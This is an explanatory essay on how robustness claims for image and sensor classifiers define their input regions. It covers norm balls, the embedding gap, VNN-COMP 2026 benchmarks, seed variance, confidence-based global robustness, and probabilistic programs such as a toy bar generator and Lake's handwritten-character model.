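# Defining the inputs that count: probabilistic programs and generative models in robustness claims for image and sensor-data classifiers

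## What a robustness claim says, and why the choice of inputs matters

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For an image classifier, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, and for a sensor-data classifier, they are readings such as speeds, temperatures or distances. Most image classifiers are now neural networks, which engineers fit to labelled examples because nobody can write the rule by hand. The network computes a score for each label and returns the one with the highest score.

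Networks that classify nearly all their test images correctly can still misclassify an image that differs from a test image by too little for a person to see. Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to this in 2013, and much work since then has tried to show that a given network does not fail in this way, at least over some set of inputs. Such a statement is a robustness claim, and the set is its input region. How useful the claim is depends on the region. For example, a proof that a pedestrian detector never errs on television static could be correct but useless for protecting pedestrians.

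Written out, the claim has the form "for every input x, if x lies in the region P, then the network's output satisfies Q":

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

where f is the network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe what a verifier (software that checks such claims) does with it: the verifier searches for a counterexample, an x inside P whose output breaks Q, and either finds one or concludes that there is none. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. It takes five measurements of the own aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles, relative speeds) and returns one of five advisories. One of its properties requires that when the intruder is straight ahead and closing, the network never returns "clear of conflict". P is then just a range for each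 measurement, and an aviation engineer can look at the ranges and judge whether they describe a real encounter.

Pixels can't be read this way. Seshia, Desai and colleagues judged in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that it is very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. Most researchers have settled for local robustness, where P is a small ball of images around one photograph and Q is the condition that they all get the same label. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a field still centred on robustness properties, with a standard query language, VNN-LIB, designed with local robustness in mind. Global robustness requires the same stability at all, or nearly all, inputs in some larger region, which someone has to define.

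### Neither every input nor the test set

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines global robustness over a rectangular box, which includes every input whose numbers each fall between a lower and an upper bound. A box may be adequate for a handful of sensor readings, but it is hopeless for images, because nearly all the images in it are random speckle. Even a grid of 9 by 9 pixels, each black or white, can be filled in 2<sup>81</sup> ways, about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and flipping a coin for each pixel practically always produces speckle. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can be filled in about 10<sup>1888</sup> ways, and nearly all of them are speckle too.

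A robustness claim over all possible inputs causes problems for both verification and training. If the verifier finds a failure, the input is probably a patch of noise. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to drawing inputs uniformly from the whole input space. If engineers try to train the failures away, they are teaching the network how to behave on inputs it will never meet. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on such inputs.

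A test set has the opposite fault, because its images are real but limited in number. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a test checks one specific input vector, whereas a proof covers every input in a region. Ten thousand correct answers therefore cover only ten thousand points, and the invisible alterations that Szegedy's group found lie right next to such points.

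Ideally, the region would lie in between and contain the images that could really turn up. Many researchers assume the manifold hypothesis, which holds that such images lie on or near a thin curved surface in the space of all pixel combinations, and that a few numbers are enough to describe any point on this surface. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with faces. Moving along the surface changes the pose or expression and still gives a face, while blending two photographs pixel by pixel generally gives something implausible. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 150,528 numbers per image, vary in only 26 to 43 independent directions.

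Estimating how many directions the surface has does not show where it lies, and the estimate itself is unreliable. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) tested eight estimation methods on artificial surfaces of known dimension. Adding a little random noise to the points made all eight less accurate, and increasing the number of points from 500 to 2,000 did not help. Cordeiro and colleagues concede that in most cases the data manifold has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around each training image. This is a return to balls, and the specification has to include thousands to hundreds of millions of images.

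### The embedding gap

A second mismatch is between the things an engineer wants to make claims about and the vectors that reach the network. Cordeiro and colleagues call it the embedding gap. Software converts each real quantity into numbers before the network receives it, and many combinations of numbers don't correspond to anything real. Their smallest example is an input with two values, Yes and No, stored as 0.0 and 1.0. A verifier can work with the exact condition "x is 0.0 or x is 1.0", but every "or" sharply increases the computation required, so people usually write 0.0 ≤ x ≤ 1.0 instead. That region also contains values such as 0.97, which represents neither Yes nor No. A proof over the wider region is still valid because it covers both real values, but a counterexample at 0.97 is a false alarm because no real input has that value.

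*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small network that steers a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, using its current and previous position readings. The safety proof needs the network to behave correctly whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre line (half the road's width plus the largest sensor error, 0.25 metres). But the network's inputs are positions rescaled from the range −4 to 4 metres onto the range 0 to 1, so the verifier works with a region from 0.09375 to 0.90625. A road engineer can check the limits in metres but would find the rescaled ones hard to interpret, and a mistake in the conversion would yield a valid proof about the wrong strip of road. The specification language that the paper introduces, also called Vehicle, lets the engineer write the condition in metres and does the conversion automatically.

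The translation takes one line of arithmetic for the car, but for a photograph it depends on the light, the lens and the camera, and nobody has a short formula for that.

### Worst-case and statistical guarantees

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that no input in a chosen region causes a failure, so a single counterexample refutes it. The proof may not hold for the deployed network, because many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers while deployed networks round. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found failures, caused by rounding, inside regions a verifier had passed as safe. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) has since given the query language a formal syntax and semantics, and a way to state which kind of number a query is about, which makes it much clearer what a proof has established. Describing a road in a query is still no easier, because the conditions are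 still arithmetic comparisons between individual numbers.

A statistical guarantee is a bound on how often failures occur, held with a stated confidence. "How often" has no meaning until someone supplies an input distribution, a rule giving how likely each input is. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) applies the idea inside a single ball, asking what share of random perturbations of one image cause an error. Li and colleagues apply it to the images themselves. Their robustness risk is the probability that an image x, drawn from a distribution D, has a failure somewhere within distance r:

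$$R = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,\text{some } x' \text{ within } r \text{ of } x \text{ causes a failure}\,\right]$$

To estimate R, draw n images, check each one, and report the share with failures. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the n that keeps the estimate within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 99% confidence, the bound requires about 26,500 draws for an error of one percentage point and 2.65 million for a tenth of a point. Neither figure depends on the size of the network or the number of pixels, which makes the method especially attractive for networks too large to prove anything about. Checking each draw for a nearby failure takes substantial additional computation. The bound holds only for inputs distributed according to D. Variation caused by weather might roughly follow D, but an attacker's choice of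 inputs will not, so even a failure rate of one in a million may offer little reassurance against an attack.

### A program that draws bars

One way to define D is with a probabilistic program, an ordinary program that also makes random choices and so defines a distribution over its outputs. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) gives a three-line example. Two lines toss fair coins, and the third, an "observe" statement, blocks every run in which both come up 0. The three remaining outcomes each have probability 1/3. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) defines probabilistic programs by the same two additions to ordinary code, random draws and conditioning on observations.

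Here is a toy program for the 9 by 9 grid. It serves an imaginary classifier with two labels, "upright" and "flat".

```
BAR(label)
1  length    := uniform(5, 9)
2  thickness := uniform(1, length / 3)
3  tilt      := uniform(-20, 20)
4  angle     := tilt if label is "upright", otherwise 90 + tilt
5  return grid with a centred bar of this length, thickness, angle
```

Run it once with the label "upright". Line 1 draws a length, say 7 pixels. Line 2 may now pick any thickness from 1 up to 7/3, and picks 1.2. Line 3 draws a tilt of 18 degrees, which line 4 keeps as the angle, measured clockwise from the vertical. Line 5 blackens each pixel whose centre falls inside the bar:

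```
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . . # . . .
. . . . . # . . .
. . . . # . . . .
. . . . # . . . .
. . . . # . . . .
. . . # . . . . .
. . . # . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

The range in line 2 depends on the result of line 1, so every bar is at least three times as long as it is thick, and the program cannot produce a square blob that is neither upright nor flat. Whoever wrote the program built in that knowledge about bars. Each picture also comes with its label, since the program started from it. By a generous count, BAR can produce a few million different grids out of the 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. With the inputs defined this way, a worst-case guarantee would cover every grid BAR can return, and a statistical guarantee would bound the share of BAR's runs that the classifier gets wrong.

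### Specifying the scene

The numbers that BAR draws describe a thing, and line 5 turns the description into pixels. Seshia and colleagues asked for specifications built in just this way. They posit a semantic feature space S, whose points describe a scene (which cars, cyclists and pedestrians are present, where they are, how the road runs), and a rendering process R that turns a scene s into an input x = R(s). Robustness then becomes a condition on scenes:

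$$\forall s, s':\; s \approx s' \Rightarrow f(R(s)) \approx f(R(s'))$$

The requirement that similar scenes get similar answers can differ a good deal from a condition on pixels. Reducing the tilt in the run above from 18 degrees to 17 turns two white pixels black. Nobody would notice the change in the bar, yet each of those pixels changes as much as it can. Blackening two pixels in a corner instead gives exactly the same pixel distance, but the result is an image that no bar would produce.

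Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, fitted the proposal into a general definition. Showing that a network fails near x requires finding an x* that belongs to a set of admissible inputs, is close enough to x, and changes the network's behaviour by at least a specified amount. Most published attacks barely restrict which inputs are admissible and measure closeness by pixel distance, and the paper calls the resulting examples "somewhat ad hoc" and possibly unrealistic. An attack on the scene instead searches S and measures closeness there.

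In that version, a misclassified input counts as a failure only if it leads the whole system, such as a car with automatic brakes, to break its own specification. This helps because the system's specification can be exact even when a definition of "pedestrian" cannot. Seshia and colleagues, for example, write the braking rule as a minimum distance from every obstacle whenever the car is moving. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) had already argued for judging attacks by the semantics and context of the surrounding system. Seshia and colleagues admit, however, that the constraints they derive from the system's rule show where to look for failures but do not amount to a specification of the network itself.

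The claim also depends heavily on R. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) lets R stand for rendering, simulation or camera capture, and lists pose, colour, texture, lighting, time of day and weather among the features. A verifier can run only rendering and simulation, so any difference between their output and a real camera's carries over into the claim. The same is true when R is a trained network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls it an obvious limitation that the formal guarantee is then only as good as the network in the specification.

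### Three requirements for an input distribution

Seshia and colleagues also wanted specifications to include how likely different inputs are, and thought probabilistic programming languages were a natural fit. Li and colleagues took up that idea and set three requirements for the distribution. It should contain the inputs that people find meaningful and concentrate on them, it should overlap as little as possible with the true boundaries between classes, and drawing many samples from it should take little computation. They believe probabilistic programs can meet all three, but the same requirements work just as well for judging a ball, an image generator or a table of sensor ranges.

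The second requirement, that the correct answer stay the same throughout a neighbourhood, is the least obvious. A robust classifier must give one answer across the whole neighbourhood, so if the correct answer changes partway, a classifier that gets everything right will fail the test. BAR tilts its bars by at most 20 degrees, well short of the 45 degrees at which an upright bar becomes a flat one. Li and colleagues reject the network's own decision regions (all the inputs to which it gives a certain label) partly because these could cross the true class boundaries. Real classes may also leave room for such a margin. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes evidence from Brown and colleagues that, in common image collections, pictures of different classes lie on surfaces that do not touch.

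Still, the second requirement is in tension with the first. Anyone would call a bar at 30 degrees upright, so it is a meaningful input, and quite possibly a harder one for the classifier than anything BAR draws. BAR never draws it, or a bar that is off centre or smudged. Widening the ranges to include such bars brings the inputs closer to the border, while narrowing them improves the robustness figure by making the pictures easier. Li and colleagues offer some help, since an author can fit the ranges to real examples instead of guessing them. But the program's structure is still a matter of the author's judgement, and a verifier cannot check "as people see them".

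## The small ball around a photograph

A norm ball contains every input within a fixed distance, the radius, of one given input. Researchers usually measure the distance in one of two ways. The maximum-change distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change in any single number. The Euclidean distance, written ℓ2, squares all the changes, adds them up and takes the square root:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \qquad\qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

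A typical radius is tiny. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with a maximum-change radius of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. An image file stores each number as a level from 0 to 255, and software divides it by 255 before the network receives it, so a radius of 1/255 lets every number move up or down by one level. A red value of 120, for example, can be 119, 120 or 121, and every other number can change independently. Nobody would see the difference, yet the ball contains 3<sup>3072</sup> storable images, more than 10<sup>1465</sup>, as long as no number starts at 0 or 255.

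Changing all 3,072 numbers by one level moves the image a Euclidean distance of √3072/255, or about 55/255. A Euclidean ball of that radius also contains images in which only one number changes, by 55 levels, so it includes images with a visible spot that the maximum-change ball excludes.

### The case for the ball

Anyone who has the photograph and the radius can reconstruct the ball exactly, without having to trust a rendering program, a trained generator or an estimate of how often it rains. If the radius is too small to change what the picture shows, every image in the ball has the photograph's label, so nobody has to label them individually. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation, and they accept that the rest of the input space is difficult to evaluate automatically. They report that Goodfellow,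 Shlens and Szegedy intended the ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

A maximum-change ball also suits verifiers because it is a lower and an upper bound for each number in the input. The leading tools at VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, pass these bounds through the network layer by layer and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. All tools get the same networks, regions and time limits. They earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

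The organisers can judge counterexamples strictly because the regions have exact edges. In earlier years, they allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples slightly outside the region. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a claim while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to lie inside the region, with no tolerance. This rule would be hard to apply to a set of inputs described only as "photographs of a foggy road".

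The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label holds throughout the ball. The networks behind one 2026 benchmark show roughly what is currently achievable on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 2/255, a network with 83.5% ordinary accuracy has a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A network of the same design for a radius of 8/255 has 57.2% ordinary accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy. These scores also depend on the verifier's time limit. A wider network has a certified accuracy of only 60.3% at 2/255, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one, so the wider network may actually be more robust.

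### Everyday changes outside the ball

Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person but, for most images, is a large one in any of these distances. For example, if the tilted bar that BAR drew earlier moves one pixel to the right, seven black pixels turn white and seven white ones turn black, so the maximum-change distance is 1, the largest possible. Rotation has much the same effect, and fog changes most of the picture by far more than a level or two.

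A robustness certificate for a small ball around a photograph gives no assurance about rain or rotation. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) separates adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from corruption robustness, which concerns changes such as blur, rain, snow and altered brightness. It also describes the German standard DIN SPEC 92001-2, which includes resistance to shifts and rotations in corruption robustness, under the name spatial robustness.

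Training for the ball also doesn't seem to help much outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They altered only background pixels more than two pixels from the pen stroke, so the digit stayed readable. The network withstood none of these attacks. Even a line drawn across the digit at a random angle fooled it, after a median of six attempts.

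One VNN-COMP benchmark, MetaRoom, does try to cover a change of viewpoint. Its proposers use a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate how much each pixel's value can vary as a camera moves, and give the verifier those ranges. The movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Because the verifier treats the pixels' ranges as independent, the region also includes combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce.

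A defender of the ball can accept all this and still call the certificate a minimum requirement. A network that gives a different answer when an image changes imperceptibly has a defect, even if it classifies foggy images well. This argument holds only if every image in the ball has the same correct label.

### Different digits inside the ball

In MNIST images, pixel brightness runs from 0 for the background to 1 for the stroke. Changing each pixel by at most 0.4 can fade part of a stroke to 0.6 and raise part of the background to 0.4, leaving them only 0.2 apart. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every digit contains the same plain grey square. So at some radius no larger than 0.5, the ball stops meeting the requirement that the correct answer stay the same throughout a neighbourhood.

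In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured how often changes within a given radius make people see a different digit. Their program starts with an image of a digit, finds the closest image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and makes the original more like it while staying within the radius. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. At a radius of 0.3, the program succeeded with 21% of its images and the human editor with 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

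They then tested a certified network on these images. Zhang and colleagues had proved that, for at least 87% of MNIST's test images, the network gives the original image's label to everything in the ball of radius 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96% of the program's 100 images, which is consistent with the proof, but it agreed with the people on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-edited images. The proof is correct, and the network has learned to ignore changes that turn one digit into another.

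Training for robustness made this fault worse. An ordinary network gave the new label to 33% of the images that people read as a new digit at radius 0.3, while the network that Madry and colleagues had trained for that radius gave it to none. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini and Tramèr, 2019) had already reported that robust training makes classifiers more vulnerable to such edits. Tramèr and colleagues also found the effect in networks trained for radii below 0.1. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data reduced the fault but did not remove it.

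Suppose a better distance always put images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels. A program could then classify any new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as the classification task itself, and Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that no simple formula works in general.

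For photographs, the documented cases start at larger radii than most certificates use. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and others in which changes of 32/255 blended one class into another. In ImageNet's larger photographs, 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like a printed shower curtain. The certificates for the CIFAR-10 networks above only go up to 8/255, so there is no evidence that their balls contain wrongly labelled images. Euclidean balls are harder to defend when the object in the picture is small. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is invisible.

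### Where the radius comes from

Keeping the radius small protects the labels, but it doesn't show that changes within that radius matter in practice. Gilmer and colleagues looked at more than fifty papers on defences against small changes and asked what real attack each defence would stop. They could not find a convincing case in which the attacker's change had to be invisible. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Spammers build their images from scratch, and people who stream pirated boxing matches can crop or re-film the picture because their viewers don't mind the changes.

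They also describe an attacker who changes nothing and waits for the classifier to make a mistake. Many of the defences they reviewed raise the error rate on unaltered inputs, which makes this attack easier. The CIFAR-10 network for radius 8/255 has an accuracy of 57.2%, so it gets about 43% of unaltered photographs wrong.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this in a separate passage. He thinks the share of the input space that causes errors matters less than whether an attacker can find the errors easily and repeat them. He says engineers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect an attacker. In one comparison he cites, a defended network is the better choice if attackers of the assumed kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. He also defends research on small changes as basic science that may later improve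 security. This seems a fair defence of studying the ball, though it doesn't establish what radius to use for any particular product.

The 2026 benchmarks suggest that test images and the size of the changes to inputs are often chosen for difficulty. For ml4acopf, a power-grid benchmark, the proposers adjusted the size of the changes by checking whether a standard attack could easily find a failure, and they say the changes do not exactly match physical laws. The CIFAR-10 benchmark with radius 1/255 excludes images that a standard attack could break and images that a simple verifier could prove robust. Such choices are sensible in a contest between verifiers, but they mean that a benchmark result is weak evidence about the danger facing a deployed system.

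### The regions in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP had 30 benchmarks in 2026, made up of 3,618 separate problems. Sorted by the proposers' descriptions, their regions look like this:

| Type of region | Benchmarks | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ball around an image | ViT, CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs, YOLO, CORA, Challenging Certified Training | 975 |
| Ranges of physical or other interpretable quantities | ACAS Xu, NN4Sys, LSNC-ReLU, cersyve, Collins RUL, ml4acopf | 603 |
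| Inputs to a trained generator | cGAN, LinearizeNN, dist_shift | 153 |
| Box fitted to a set of altered inputs | MetaRoom, safeNLP | 1,180 |
| Artificial or recycled problems for testing verifiers | SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU, TLL Verify Bench, Relusplitter | 312 |
| No description published | Seven benchmarks | 395 |

CORA's proposers mention only "a given input set", which for an image classifier very probably means a ball. Some benchmarks belong in two rows. Collins RUL, which estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts, includes changes of 5% to 40% around recorded sensor readings. These changes also form a ball, but an engineer can judge whether a sensor might be off by 5%. safeNLP's proposers reword each sentence many times, convert each version into 30 numbers, and take the smallest box that contains all the versions.

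Balls are still the usual choice for image classifiers. The main exceptions are MetaRoom and dist_shift, which uses a generator to distort digits. The three generator benchmarks together make up about 4% of the problems. Ranges of interpretable quantities are common when the network has only a few inputs and they already have meanings, like the five measurements in ACAS Xu.

### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

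Even with an agreed radius, a certificate describes only one trained network. Training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, examined how much the seed affects certified robustness. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the seed, and stopped training each one at 99.4% accuracy. They then ran a leading verifier on the same 100 test images for each network, allowing up to five minutes per image.

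| Maximum-change radius | Mean share of images certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The networks' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified shares differed by as much as 83 points. Two networks with nearly the same test accuracy can therefore differ greatly in what a verifier can prove about them.

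The same experiment on images of the Martian surface, which the networks sorted by whether they showed frost, gave smaller but still large deviations of 4.9 to 11.8 points. The largest occurred at a radius of 0.0009. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, this radius is less than a quarter of one level, so the ball contains no other image that a file could store at that precision. The verifier's proof then covers brightness values between the levels, which are like the 0.97 that means neither Yes nor No.

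Choosing the best-scoring seed does not reliably solve the problem. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and compared the networks' scores on each. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, so seeds that scored well on one half tended to score well on the other. On the frost images the correlation fell as low as 0.31.

They also collected 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness. Each paper's largest improvement was between 2 and 10 points, and none gave a confidence interval. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Le and Cao tested only ten seeds and one network design, and they used ordinary training. Networks trained specifically for certification may vary less. Still, a two-point gain from a single training run is weak evidence for a new method.

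### All inputs on which the network is confident

A region can also be defined without a model of the world or reference to individual photographs. If it includes every possible input, the claim is global robustness at a fixed distance ε, which no useful classifier can satisfy. A classifier that assigns two different labels has a boundary between them, and inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close.

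One way round the boundary is to limit the change in a score instead of the label. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* takes this route and tests its method on 817 problems, some of them with image networks. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, instead exempt inputs on which the network is unsure. A standard formula, softmax, turns the network's scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the confidence is the largest of them:

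$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a threshold τ and a box B of possible inputs, the requirement becomes:

$$\forall x, y \in B:\;\; |x-y| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{conf}(x) > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(x) = \mathrm{class}(y)$$

The idea assumes that a good network has low confidence near its boundaries. Proving the property takes a lot of computation because the verifier has to track two inputs through the network at once. The original tool had handled networks of at most 15 neurons.

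Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, made the method much more scalable. Their tool, TwoSafe, tracks the difference between the two inputs at every layer, which gives tighter bounds than following each input separately and subtracting at the end. They also introduced a weaker, symmetric version of the property, which counts a disagreement as a failure only if the network is confident about both inputs. Suppose a network is 95% sure that a picture shows a dog, but 60% sure that it shows a cat after a small change. With a confidence threshold of 80%, this violates the original property but not the symmetric one. A system that passes all answers below 80% to a person would not act on the "cat" answer.

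This table gives the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved each version within two hours:

| Network | Inputs | Neurons | ε | One input confident | Both confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1 s) | 0.6 (2 s) |
| Particle detector at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (1 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
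| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (3 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

The activity network is the largest but among the quickest to verify, probably in part because its training used a technique known to make verification easier. For this network, the box B is the entire normalised input space, so the proof also covers people whose movements are in no test set. None of the four networks classifies images, and CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs, far more than the 561 here.

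These proofs do not assume that high confidence means an input is meaningful, and a calculation with BAR's 9 by 9 grids shows that meaningless inputs can also get high confidence. Suppose a classifier scores "upright" by counting the black pixels in the centre column and "flat" by counting those in the centre row. It correctly labels every bar that BAR draws, with at least 88% confidence. The tilted bar from earlier scores 3 against 1, which gives a confidence of e<sup>3</sup>/(e<sup>3</sup> + e<sup>1</sup>), or 0.88. If a coin toss sets each pixel instead, the two scores differ by 2 or more in 45% of the resulting speckle grids, which therefore get at least as much confidence as that bar. Raising the threshold to 95% excludes the bar but keeps 21% of the speckle.

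The classifier also passes the test for global robustness at a threshold of 0.88. If each pixel changes by at most 0.1, the difference between the scores changes by at most 1.6, which cannot overturn a lead of 2. The proof is valid for the bars, but it also covers about 10<sup>24</sup> grids of speckle.

Lowering a network's confidence also shrinks the region. If both scores are divided by ten, every label stays the same, but no grid gets a confidence above 69%. With a threshold of 70%, the region is then empty, so the classifier passes with no guarantee about any bar. An engineer can detect this by counting how many real test inputs reach the threshold, but that again requires a collection of real inputs.

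## Handwritten characters: a program that draws the inputs

A network's confidence does not separate bars from speckle, so the region of inputs that count has to be defined another way. Li and colleagues define it with a program that draws handwritten characters. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had already written such a program for *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), to study how people learn a new symbol from a single example. Their method, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), describes each character as a set of instructions for moving a pen.

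The recipes come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean and scripts invented for television. Lake's group paid online workers to copy the printed characters with a mouse or trackpad, and recorded both their movements and the finished images. Twenty people drew each character. BPL's statistics came from 30 of the alphabets, and the tests used the other 20.

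### From random choices to pixels

To generate a character, BPL first picks the number of strokes, using the frequencies in the 30 alphabets. A stroke lasts from putting the pen down to lifting it. Suppose BPL picks two. It then divides each stroke into one or more movements, separated by brief pauses of the pen. Characters with many strokes tend to have simpler ones, so the frequencies for this step depend on the number of strokes. In this example, each stroke gets a single movement.

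BPL picks each movement from a library of 1,250 typical ones, which Lake and colleagues made by sorting about 55,000 recorded movements into groups. When a stroke has several movements, each choice depends on the previous one, which lets the program reproduce common patterns such as right angles. Suppose it picks a straight line downwards for the first stroke and a straight line to the right for the second. Five random control points then set the exact shape of each line, and another random number sets its size.

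The first stroke most often starts near the top left. BPL starts each later stroke at a position independent of the earlier strokes (34% of the time), at the start of an earlier stroke (5%), at the end of one (11%) or somewhere along one (50%). Suppose the second stroke starts halfway along the first. That completes the recipe, and the character looks like a capital T lying on its side.

To draw the character, BPL moves the control points slightly, alters the sizes, slides the joint a little, and rescales and shifts the whole figure. It can't change the number of strokes or which stroke joins which. Two drawings from the same recipe, reduced to a 9 by 9 grid, might look like this:

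```
. . . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . . .
. . # . . . . . .      . . . # . . . . .
. . # . . . . . .      . . . # . . . . .
. . # . . . . . .      . . # # # # . . .
. . # # # # # . .      . . # . . . # . .
. . # . . . . . .      . . # . . . . . .
. . # . . . . . .      . . # . . . . . .
. . # . . . . . .      . . # . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . . .
```

The real grid has 105 by 105 pixels. BPL follows the path of the pen and puts up to two units of ink at each point, divided among the four nearest pixels. For example, a point at column 40.3, row 52.6 that gets the full two units adds 0.7 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.84 units to the pixel at column 40, row 53. A filter then widens the line, and any value above 1 becomes 1. Each pixel's final value, ρ, is the probability that the pixel is black.

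Two kinds of noise follow. BPL blurs the image by a random amount and then flips each pixel with probability ε, so the final probability of black is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho + \varepsilon\,(1-\rho)$$

BPL picks ε uniformly at random between 0.0001 and 0.5. At the lowest value, about one of the 11,025 pixels flips. At the highest, each pixel is equally likely to be black or white, so the character disappears. The noise helps the program match its recipes to existing images, but it would be unwanted in a test of a classifier. Li and colleagues shrink the drawings to 28 by 28 pixels and "regularize" them to mimic Omniglot, which presumably removes most of the noise.

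### Human judges

BPL can also work backwards from one image of a character that was not in its training data, searching for likely recipes and then running them to make new drawings of the same character. Lake and colleagues asked people to tell such drawings from human ones. In the main test, each judge saw 49 pairs of grids. In each pair, one grid had nine drawings by people and the other had nine by the program. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Other judges watched films of characters being drawn, or compared characters that people and the program had invented.

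| What the judges compared | Correct answers | Judges reliably above chance |
|---|---|---|
| New drawings of a given character | 52% | 3 of 48 |
| Films of a given character being drawn | 59% | 6 of 30 |
| New characters in the style of a given alphabet | 49% | 8 of 35 |
| Entirely new characters | 57% | 11 of 32 |
| Entirely new characters that reuse earlier strokes | 51% | 2 of 25 |

The first row matters most for testing a classifier, because the classifier's labels are existing characters. When Lake's group tripled the amount of variation in the program's drawings, other judges could tell which drawings were the program's 80% of the time.

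Lake's group deliberately removed some clues from the test by rendering the human and machine strokes with the same software and manually matching the sizes of the program's characters to those of human drawings. The judges therefore compared the shapes of the strokes, while a classifier receives pixels and could react to the differences in ink or size that the test had removed. The judges also did not say which character each drawing showed, so a drawing could look human to them and still be hard to read.

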